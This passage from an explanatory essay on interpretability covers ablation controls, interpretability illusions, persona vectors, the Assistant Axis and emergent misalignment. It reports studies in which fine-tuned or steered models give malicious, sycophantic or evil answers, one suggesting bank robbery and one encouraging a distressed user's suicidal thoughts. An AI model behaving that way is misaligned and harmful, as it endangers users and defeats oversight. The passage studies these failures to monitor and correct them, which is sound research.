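| h₂ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| h₃ | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Only h₃ is necessary for the network to copy its input. The last column shows that a sufficiency test can mislead, because a researcher can produce any output by setting h₂ by hand, even though h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs. Tests of whether the network uses a representation should therefore insert values that it produces without intervention.

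Tests of necessity can mislead in the other direction, making a component look unnecessary even though the network relies on it in ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues mention work by McGrath and colleagues in which normally inactive components took over when the researchers ablated another component.

### A sound intervention, step by step

Suppose researchers have found a direction that seems to represent that the user doesn't know about a problem, and they suspect that the model's warnings depend on it. They collect 200 new business plans that each contain a hidden loss. The plans need to be new because a direction can overfit to details of the examples used to find it. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with different names, objects and places, and found that overfitting was a concern when the training examples contained only a few names.

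The researchers first need a baseline, which is how often the model mentions the loss when nobody intervenes. They then remove a quarter of the direction, then half, and so on, to see how the response changes with the dose. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of the direction removed | Plans where the model mentions the loss | Same-sized change in a random direction |
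|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| One quarter | 84% | 90% |
| One half | 71% | 89% |
| Three quarters | 52% | 90% |
| All | 35% | 88% |

If the warning depends on how strongly the network represents her ignorance, warnings should fall steadily as the dose increases. If they stayed constant until the largest dose and then vanished, damage to the network would be a more likely explanation, though some mechanisms do have thresholds.

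The random control should change the activation by the same amount as the original ablation. Ablating a random direction removes almost nothing, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions an activation usually has only a small component along any random direction. The researchers should subtract a random vector of the same length as the one they removed. A stricter control would use a direction that the network relies on for something unrelated, such as identifying whether the product is a food, since the network may be insensitive to changes along random directions.

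The model also has to remain competent. If it can no longer subtract 26 from 20, it will stop mentioning losses for a reason unrelated to its motives. The researchers can test this with ordinary arithmetic and reading questions, and by checking whether its text is still fluent.

Finally, the intervention should change only the expected behaviours. If the direction represents her not knowing about the loss, removing it should still leave the model able to give the right figure when she asks what she earns per box. If the model now calls the plan profitable, the researchers have probably removed its representation of the loss. Adding the direction should make the model explain the loss even to someone who has just said she knows about it. Steering for character traits, which comes next, needs the same controls.

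### When the search creates the pathway

Even a direction that controls behaviour reliably may play no part in the network's ordinary computation. In the small network, take the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂. On input 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching along this direction from a run on input 5 changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched. The patch works by using the difference in h₁ between the two runs to change h₂, which affects the output. In ordinary runs h₂ never varies, and h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output.

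Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John then gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model predicts "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier work had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this, but an automatic search for directions that change the prediction found one inside that block. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" (the difference between their logits) by 46.7% on average. Patching the whole block, which contains the direction, increased the preference by 8%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights cancel, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

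In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They applied the same test to h₃, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the small network. After they removed the part of that direction that the output weights cancel, the patch moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 when it should have reached 5, so the test would reject a good direction. They also noted that patching the feed-forward directions in GPT-2 changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, and took this as a failure to find anything.

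Their objection to the test is good, but it does not explain why the whole block had no such effect, or why random weights worked as well. A pathway that is active only during the intervention may satisfy someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour, but it can't explain why the model warned the woman, because the pathway was inactive at the time.

### Activations the network never produces

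The small network also never produces the patched values (3, 2, 1) without intervention, because its values always have the form (x, 0, x). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention and found that all of them pushed activations away from their natural range. They add that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

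The researchers built a small circuit to show how this can matter. It uses three units to sort inputs into two classes, A and B. Inputs from class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to two B activations. The circuit answered A both times, as a steering experiment would predict. But in one case the third unit alone produced the answer, so the circuit reached it by a route that no natural input takes.

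In an extended version, the same change had no visible side effect in one context but led to a wrong third answer in another. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat their interventions in varied contexts and report how far they shift activations from natural ones. Some shifts are harmless, such as those along directions that later weights ignore. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by penalizing unnatural activations when training an intervention, but they warn that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

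### Several algorithms in one network

So far the question has been whether the network uses one particular representation. A motive also involves an order of steps: the model registers the loss, registers that she doesn't know about it, and therefore speaks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a definition of what it is for a network to carry out a given series of steps. It does so if there is a suitable translation between the network and the algorithm under which interventions on both have matching effects:

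τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Their example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the network must determine whether the pairs either both match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues had found this algorithm in a trained network, but only after rotating its activation space, since no groups of individual neurons corresponded to the steps. Researchers score such a match by *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is how often the network's output after an intervention agrees with the algorithm's.

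In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether tests of this kind lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible part of it, or *circuit*, by itself, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They listed the consistent ways of interpreting each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

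They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for each in the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accepts either case. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, in a total of 159 different ways.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ from these toy networks, but say someone would have to show why the problem should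 disappear at scale.

Motives should be easier to tell apart than the two XOR algorithms. The algorithms agree on every possible input, so no test of behaviour could separate them, whereas honesty and approval-seeking lead to different answers when the truth is unwelcome. Fewer explanations were found for networks with several tasks, which also suggests that fewer explanations fit when each must cover many behaviours at once.

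### Alignment through any map

The number of matches also depends on which translations researchers allow. Geiger and colleagues needed only a rotation, which is a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. Roughly, a powerful enough map can use that information to compute the algorithm's steps and supply whatever activation makes the later layers give the right output, so the map performs computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

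In experiments, this happened even when the network could not perform the task. Sutter and colleagues used the task about Mary and John with Pythia language models. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, while linear maps came close to that only on a fully trained model.

With unrestricted maps, a researcher could align the same network with both "mention the loss because she doesn't know" and "mention the loss because she will like the frankness", on any set of prompts where the two give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. But their experiments measured accuracy on held-out examples, so this caveat is only limited reassurance. Researchers can guard against the problem by keeping the maps simple and repeating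 the search on an untrained copy of the network. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging these questions by generalisation and prediction.

Researchers never settled a similar argument about whether a complex probe might learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

### Prediction and control, or agreement between methods

One response is to stop expecting a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does, and they interpret Wu and colleagues' defence as partly pragmatic. This might be enough for an interpretationist about motives, provided the predictions cover enough situations.

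A representationalist needs more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations at each layer. They argue that a network has a single ideal explanation of the second kind. The XOR results don't refute this claim, but they show that researchers' current criteria would often fail to identify that explanation.

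The other response, which Méloux and colleagues take from Vilas and colleagues, is to trust an explanation only after it has passed several different kinds of test. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small that carries the order of the names, which they found in addition to the misleading direction in the feed-forward block. They searched for a direction that changed the output, and separately calculated which direction would most shift the attention of the later components that copy the name. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Patching along either usually made the model rank the wrong name above the right one, and removing the part that the later components could not read made little difference. The researchers also identified the earlier components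 that write to the direction.

This agreement is strong evidence because the first method relied on outputs and the second on the network's internal connections, so they were unlikely to share the same error. Agreement between two probes trained on the same labelled answers would be much weaker evidence. If the honest answers in the training set were also the ones users liked, both probes could have learned to detect popularity.

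### Reasons vectors

Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a formal account of what a neuron's activity is evidence for. They start with a set of possible situations, such as a collection of prompts, and record the neuron's activation in each. The resulting list is its *reasons vector*, r. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. Starting from prior probabilities b, the neuron's activity changes the probability of each situation w in proportion to

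b(w) · e^r(w)

The strength with which the neuron "speaks for" a proposition is half the logarithm of the change in its odds:

strength = ½ log(odds after / odds before)

A neuron might have activations 2, 1, 0 and 0 on four equally likely business plans, of which the first two lose money. The odds that a plan loses money then rise from 1 to (e² + e)/(1 + 1), or about 5.05, which gives a strength of 0.81. If the first and third plans are for food companies, the same neuron also supports "this is a food company" with strength 0.41. The account therefore doesn't require a single label for a polysemantic neuron. Researchers can also add the vectors of several neurons to interpret them as a group.

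Hornischer and Leitgeb tested whether these strengths predict the effects of interventions. In a small language model, they found the five positions in the last layer that counted most strongly for a film review being positive. When they changed these and the five that counted most strongly against it, the model's answer became negative for 97.9% of the reviews it had correctly classified as positive. The reverse intervention succeeded 98.6% of the time. But with only two labels available, almost anything that disrupts one answer produces the other. Their test on an image classifier was harder because the intervention had to produce one particular digit out of ten, and it succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits. The interventions were also large. The first one set each of the five leading positions to its average minus five times its current value, which may well be outside the natural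 range.

The method's results depend on which situations researchers include. If the users with loss-making plans in the collection are exactly the ones who like frankness, a neuron will be an equally strong reason to believe "the plan loses money" and "the user likes frankness". The account also covers only reasons for belief. A neuron that is a strong reason to believe the plan loses money may help explain why the model believes this, but not why it tells the user.

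### From use to motive

If the direction that represents her not knowing about the loss passes every control, and several independent methods agree on it, then the model warns her partly because she doesn't know. That is evidence against the model following a script in which criticism comes next. It is also evidence against the model suspecting a test, since a model trying to show it had spotted a planted error would mention the error whether or not she knew. But an honest model or a caring one could depend on this direction, and so could one that seeks approval, because people are seldom grateful to hear what they already know.

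To tell those three apart, researchers need to intervene on something that is relevant to only some of them, such as the model's representation of her savings or of how she will react. This can show what the warning depends on, but the motive also includes the warning's purpose. Even if the warning depended on her savings, the model might be protecting them to get a good rating.

A model that uses a representation in one task may not use it in others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria define representation relative to a single task, which makes claims about representations less general and so less explanatory. A direction that controls warnings about coffee boxes might have no effect when a novelist asks the same model about a weak draft.

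## Trait directions found by steering

A direction that worked for both business plans and novels would be a better candidate for a motive, so some researchers start from the trait instead of the task. A *trait direction* is a direction in activation space that separates responses showing a trait from responses lacking it, and that strengthens or weakens the trait when used for steering. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for finding such directions, which it calls *persona vectors*.

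### Making a persona vector

The method starts with a description of the trait in ordinary language. It then uses five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026, *Steering at the Source*). One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. One question for the trait "evil" asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.

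A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard responses that don't match what the prompt demanded. They average the activations over all the tokens of each remaining response and compute a vector v for each layer with the same subtraction as in the two-number example. They then steer with the vector at several layers and keep the layer that works best, which is usually in the middle or somewhat later.

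Researchers can monitor the trait by projecting new activations onto the vector. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this using system prompts, written by another model, that called for a trait to different degrees. The projections rose roughly in line with the degree requested, though only weakly for hallucination. But they may not track dispositions that the model has without being prompted.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors from each of two small open models, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The vectors also predicted personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

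*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) is the broadest follow-up, covering 53 traits in the open models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. At full strength, steering raised the hallucination score of Qwen3-8B by 38.6 points on average across layers, and the sycophancy score of gpt-oss-20b by 32.7. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the evil examples, Zeng and colleagues took the evil vector from a fine-tuned variant that was less likely to refuse, and added it to the original model. The original model's evil score then reached an average of 61.6 at the best layer, with a standard deviation of 44, so some responses were thoroughly evil and others hardly evil at all. In some of the low-scoring responses, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) identified that the response was becoming harmful, and the model changed course.

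Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b already scored at least 70 for empathy and trustworthiness, so steering had little room to raise those scores. It raised trustworthiness in Qwen3-8B by only 0.1 points and lowered empathy in gpt-oss-20b by 8.4, though it could still raise "excessive validation" in gpt-oss-20b by 35. Adding a vector is therefore a poor way to study virtues that a model shows by default. Subtracting it would be more informative, but Zeng and colleagues did not do so systematically. They also ran no random-vector controls and used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own responses.

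### What the vector contains

A persona vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of responses. Since the activations come from the response's own tokens, some of the difference reflects words the model has already written. A network has to track a text's warmth to continue it warmly, whatever made the text warm.

The responses in one set can also have different motives. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) sorted the evil responses used to make their vectors into four categories from the psychologist Roy Baumeister, including harm as a means to an end and harm for pleasure. An evil vector averages over both kinds of response. A kindness vector made the same way could average over responses that show concern for the user, responses that aim to please, and responses that merely obey the system prompt.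 It might represent a motive, a style of speech, or the concept of a kind of character.

### Evidence for style

An attention block contains *heads* that work in parallel, each selecting its own information from earlier positions. Izawa and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the persona vectors for six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same three heads in layer 20 contributed most to all six vectors, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering any one of these heads raised the trait scores.

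They then used the system prompt to tell the Qwen model to show a trait. When they set the outputs of the highest-contributing heads in three layers to zero, the trait scores fell sharply, while the text stayed coherent and the model did as well as before on a test of general knowledge. Removing random heads did not lower the trait scores.

Izawa and colleagues named the heads *Style Modulation Heads*. Heads that work equally well for malice and jokes are unlikely to be the source of either. But a head can carry different content at different times, so these heads might carry more than style. Hallucination, for example, involves what a model asserts as well as how it talks. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful responses are more than stylistic, because amplifying harmful traits through these heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the whole residual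 stream did.

The removal experiment also used a prompt that told the model to show the trait, so it only shows which heads carry the trait under instruction. A model that is kind without instructions might not depend on those heads.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) offers more evidence that these directions represent style rather than character. Vectors extracted with prompts meant to bring out a style had a much weaker effect when the model wrote summaries or emails. Character that is firm in Aristotle's sense should persist from conversation to email, although a summary gives a writer fewer chances to show kindness.

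### Evidence for a kind of character

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, before it was trained as an assistant. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character, Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a text about Alex finding a wallet. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write well enough for the method to work. Traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

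Adding these early vectors to the finished assistant still pushed it towards the traits, though later vectors generally worked better. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining. Post-training weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, mainly when the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers, but it did not erase the directions.

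The evil direction appeared before there was an assistant whose motive it could be. The network probably used it to track what the people in a text were like. Steering the assistant along it may therefore work by making the network treat the speaker as an evil person and write accordingly. This fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which post-training selects a character that the network can already write. But later training may have changed what the direction does. Hofweber and colleagues argued that such training can turn a state used for prediction into a belief, and it might similarly turn a representation of other people's kindness into part of what makes the assistant kind.

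Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors *gateway features* because each one gives access to a wide range of behaviour already in the weights. They note that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has essentially no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the direction selects the processing that follows. They also describe work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For the default assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but the phishing email also gets a high reading when the model plays an evil character. If that is right, the persona vector comes before the motive, because it helps determine which character is speaking, while a different direction tracks what that character wants.

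### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues computed from 275 roles, is the clearest case of a direction for a character. Steering models away from the Assistant made them stop identifying as AI systems. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen, but under steering it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

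Lu and colleagues also tested the axis on prompts that tell a model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. The three models gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5–4.5% of the same requests without a role. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful responses much less common.

A gentler intervention, *activation capping*, changes an activation only when its reading on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

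h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

In the two-number example, the activation (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6. With τ = 4, capping adds 1.4 times v, which raises the reading to 4. Capping leaves readings above 4 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the threshold near the average reading for the model's default responses and applied capping at several layers. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability.

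Readings also fell without steering when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed a model to reflect on its own nature, but stayed high when the models helped with code. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping helped prevent this response. This is better evidence about what normally causes the model's behavior than ordinary steering provides, because the reading dropped by itself and capping restored it to a typical value.

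But a model's closeness to the Assistant doesn't measure how kind it is. Lu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52) between a model's reading on the Assistant direction in one turn and how often it gave harmful answers in the next. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harm. A low reading seems to make it easier for the model to adopt other characters, and its behavior then depends on which one it adopts.

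### Different vectors with the same effect

If steering identified the source of a trait, vectors made for other purposes should not work as well. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested this for sycophancy. They built one vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, and borrowed others that Lu and colleagues had made for the roles of Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. The test questions stated a user's opinion on a philosophical issue and offered two answers, one of which agreed with the user. The measure was

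log p(agreeing answer) − log p(other answer)

On average, the role vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction on Gemma 2 27B and 98% on Qwen 3 32B. The role vectors were nearly at right angles to the purpose-built one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

The result for Qwen is weaker than it looks because random vectors of the same strength also reduced its sycophancy. The role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average on Qwen, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 on Gemma. Roles such as Peacekeeper, which should have increased sycophancy, had weak and inconsistent effects.

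A sceptic may disagree with a user because the user is wrong, or because sceptics tend to disagree. Qwen, steered towards the Skeptic, replied "I must respectfully disagree" when a user claimed that water is an element. In a small test, it answered all 16 factual claims correctly, but so did the unsteered model, so the test shows only that steering did not reduce accuracy on those claims. The main questions were about philosophical opinions, where agreeing less does not make a model more honest.

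A linear approximation also shows why many vectors should work. If J describes how small changes in the activations affect the output, steering with vector v at strength α changes the output by approximately αJv. If Ju = 0 for another vector u, adding v + u has about the same effect as adding v. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, conclude that steering alone cannot show which direction represents a trait. In their experiments on five traits, adding random directions at right angles to v made little difference to the output.

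Their most striking pair of vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (a cosine similarity of −0.54) but gave similar sentiment scores. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. The algebra doesn't depend on such cases and applies to any direction that has no effect on the later layers.

### From steering to kindness

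Suppose that adding v makes a model kinder. The conclusion that v is the model's kindness needs several steps:

1. Adding v makes the model's answers kinder.
2. So a high reading along v is a state of the model that produces kind answers.
3. So this state produces the model's kind answers when nobody is steering it.
4. So v is the model's kindness, in the sense of what it acts from when it is kind.

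The first step is an observation that researchers can check with the controls described earlier, but it still depends on what the judge counts as kind. A model steered towards warmth might tell the woman with the coffee company how brave she is without mentioning that she loses $6 on every box, and a judge who looks for warmth would score it highly.

The second step assumes that steering puts the model into a state it can reach without steering. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this assumption on two simple tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They hid the task by giving the models examples with scrambled answers, then found steering vectors that restored much of the correct behaviour. If those vectors recreated the model's natural state, copying in the activation from an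 unscrambled prompt at the same layer should also have worked, but it had less than 2% of the effect of copying activations at that layer and all later ones. The successful vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between activations on scrambled and unscrambled prompts, and vectors of that typical length did little.

These were only two tasks, chosen because steering worked well on them, and persona vectors are less extreme. But Zeng and colleagues' strongest setting moved activations by 2.5 times the average gap between responses with and without the trait.

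The third step fails even if the second is sound. Suppose a woman takes a drug and then gives $100 to a stranger. The drug has put her into a state that can produce generosity, but this doesn't explain why she gave money to her neighbour last month. The drug may have strengthened the concern that usually moves her, or it may have made her careless about money or eager to be liked. To find out, one could block the drug's target on an ordinary day and see whether she still gives. If she gives just as much, her usual generosity has another source. If she gives less, one would still have to check that the blocker hadn't made her too tired to give.

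The fourth step fails if the state normally contributes to kind behaviour without being about anyone's good. A calm mood, for example, may make a person kinder without being their motive. An experiment by Shih and colleagues suggests how to test what a state is about. They trained models to track how the state of a task changed over a series of moves, then altered the models' internal record of that state without changing the visible text. The models' next step followed from the altered record in 80% of cases for one version of the task and 91% for another. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the models were using the record as information about the state of the task.

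Researchers could test kindness in a similar way by adding v and rerunning the coffee case with and without the accountant. If v represents concern for the woman's good, the steered model's choice of topic should depend on what would help her in each conversation. If v represents only a warm style, the model will sound equally warm in both conversations and its choice of topic will not improve.

### Removing the direction from ordinary kindness

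Ablating v while the model is being kind without having been told to be would test the third step. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) ran a similar experiment on one of the ways Llama 3.3 70B responds to prompts that press against its trained values. Before the model began to write, a probe on its activations predicted with 87% accuracy how it would respond. Adding a direction for this behaviour raised its rate from 0% to 86%. Ablating the direction cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of the same length changed nothing. A second direction, found using different items, had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the first and an even stronger effect when ablated. The steering result shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, and the ablations show that the model normally relies on it.

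To test for kindness, researchers would start with ordinary conversations that have no instructions about character. They would set the model's activation along the kindness direction v to its average for neutral answers, not to zero. They would then score what the model does for the user separately from how warm it sounds.

| If v mainly represents | Ablating it during ordinary kind answers should |
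|---|---|
| A style of speech | Make the tone colder, but leave the warning about the loss |
| The Assistant as a character | Weaken the warning along with unrelated habits, such as refusing harmful requests |
| Concern for the user's good | Weaken the warning, but leave the model able to say what she earns per box when she asks |
| Something the model does not normally use | Change nothing |

The third result would not rule out a wish for approval, which could also make the model volunteer useful warnings. Researchers would need to repeat the ablation in cases where helping the woman and pleasing her require different answers. The last result would also be ambiguous, because other components might have compensated for the ablation.

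## One mechanism across many situations

Suppose one of these ablations shows that the model's warning about the coffee boxes depends on a direction for concern about the user. If the model has a virtue in Aristotle's sense, its answers to a man who has found a lump in his neck and to a novelist with a weak draft should depend on the same concern.

Three separate habits could produce the same three answers. Training might have taught the model to point out losses in business plans, send people with lumps to a doctor, and criticise flat dialogue, with each habit triggered by its own cue. Suppose a retired man asks for help with a letter inviting his friends to invest in a herbal cure. The letter has no cost table, and he hasn't asked about anyone's health. A model with only the three habits may polish the letter without comment, while a model that aims to help people understand the likely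 consequences of their choices has a reason to raise concerns.

### Testing across contexts

In a *cross-context test*, researchers find a mechanism in one setting and intervene on it in another. For example, they find a direction in conversations about business plans and remove or strengthen it in conversations about symptoms. They repeat this for every pair of settings and record the effects in a matrix. Each effect can be expressed as a transfer ratio:

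T(A → B) = (effect in B of the direction found in A) / (effect in B of the direction found in B)

A ratio near 1 means the direction found in A works about as well in B as B's own direction, and a ratio near 0 means it has little effect in B.

The next table uses invented numbers. Two models each give honest warnings in 90% of conversations in every setting. The entries show how many percentage points that rate falls when researchers ablate a direction.

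| Model | Direction found in | Fall on business plans | Fall on symptoms | Fall on novel drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business plans | 55 | 50 | 44 |
| 1 | Symptoms | 48 | 58 | 45 |
| 1 | Novel drafts | 46 | 49 | 50 |
| 2 | Business plans | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Symptoms | 2 | 58 | 4 |
| 2 | Novel drafts | 3 | 2 | 50 |

The business-plan direction has a transfer ratio of 44/50 = 0.88 on novel drafts in model 1 and 0.02 in model 2. Model 1 seems to have one shared mechanism, while model 2 seems to have three local ones. A researcher who ablated each direction only in its own setting would get identical results from both models.

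Model 2 could still have a single concern for honesty. Its middle layers might detect trouble separately in plans, symptoms and drafts, and later layers might combine these signals into one reason to speak. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several layers to find out.

The settings also have to differ in more than their topic. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

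### Bad conduct that spreads

The best evidence that one mechanism can operate in many situations comes from bad conduct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% across a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course. This suggests that the model had generalised from what the insecure answers implied about the assistant rather than from the code itself. Nadaf did not find this contrast in experiments on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, where models trained on the educational version gave misaligned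 answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2% for the insecure version.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Training on good advice in the same areas did not cause it. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

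To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They then steered with the 1,000 features that looked most promising and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The feature had become more active in every misaligned model they examined, whatever the subject of the training. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the evaluation.

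### Latent attribution

A feature that becomes more active after training may not cause the behaviour that researchers care about. To look for causes more directly, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, gave one model the same prompt many times and paired its good answers with its bad ones. For each answer, they estimated how much each feature had contributed:

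attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation on a token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation would affect the loss, which is lower when the answer is more probable. Suppose that moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.2, and that the activation is 3 units above average in that direction. The attribution is then 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the activation were average in that direction, the attribution would be zero, even if the feature could have strongly affected the answer, so the formula picks out features that probably did contribute.

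Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtracted each feature's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad one, then checked the leading features by steering. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature came first in both searches. Adding it to models without these problems increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

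This feature was most active on heated political writing, and steering with it produced incendiary rhetoric, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. The two kinds of bad answer may share a tendency to go to extremes, which is not a motive like malice or a desire to flatter.

### A real transfer matrix

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, came closer to the test described above. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They then ranked each copy's attention heads by how much each head pushed the activations in a misaligned direction. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in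 the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

Next they copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one model into another and measured how strongly the second model preferred misaligned answers. The table shows the effect of the copied outputs as a fraction of the effect of a model's own heads, so 1 means the two effects were equal.

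| Outputs taken from | Into the medical model | Into the financial model | Into the sports model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial model | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports model | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

This looks much more like model 1 than model 2. However, the transfer test used only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the answers that the other models judged. All three models had also learned the same task, giving bad advice.

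Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B process the same text as the words of a reckless speaker and as the words of a careful one, and used this to extract a shared set of directions from the model. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made almost no difference. But removing them from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. A mechanism may therefore be necessary for a disposition to form even if other things also help maintain it.

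### Where the sharing stops

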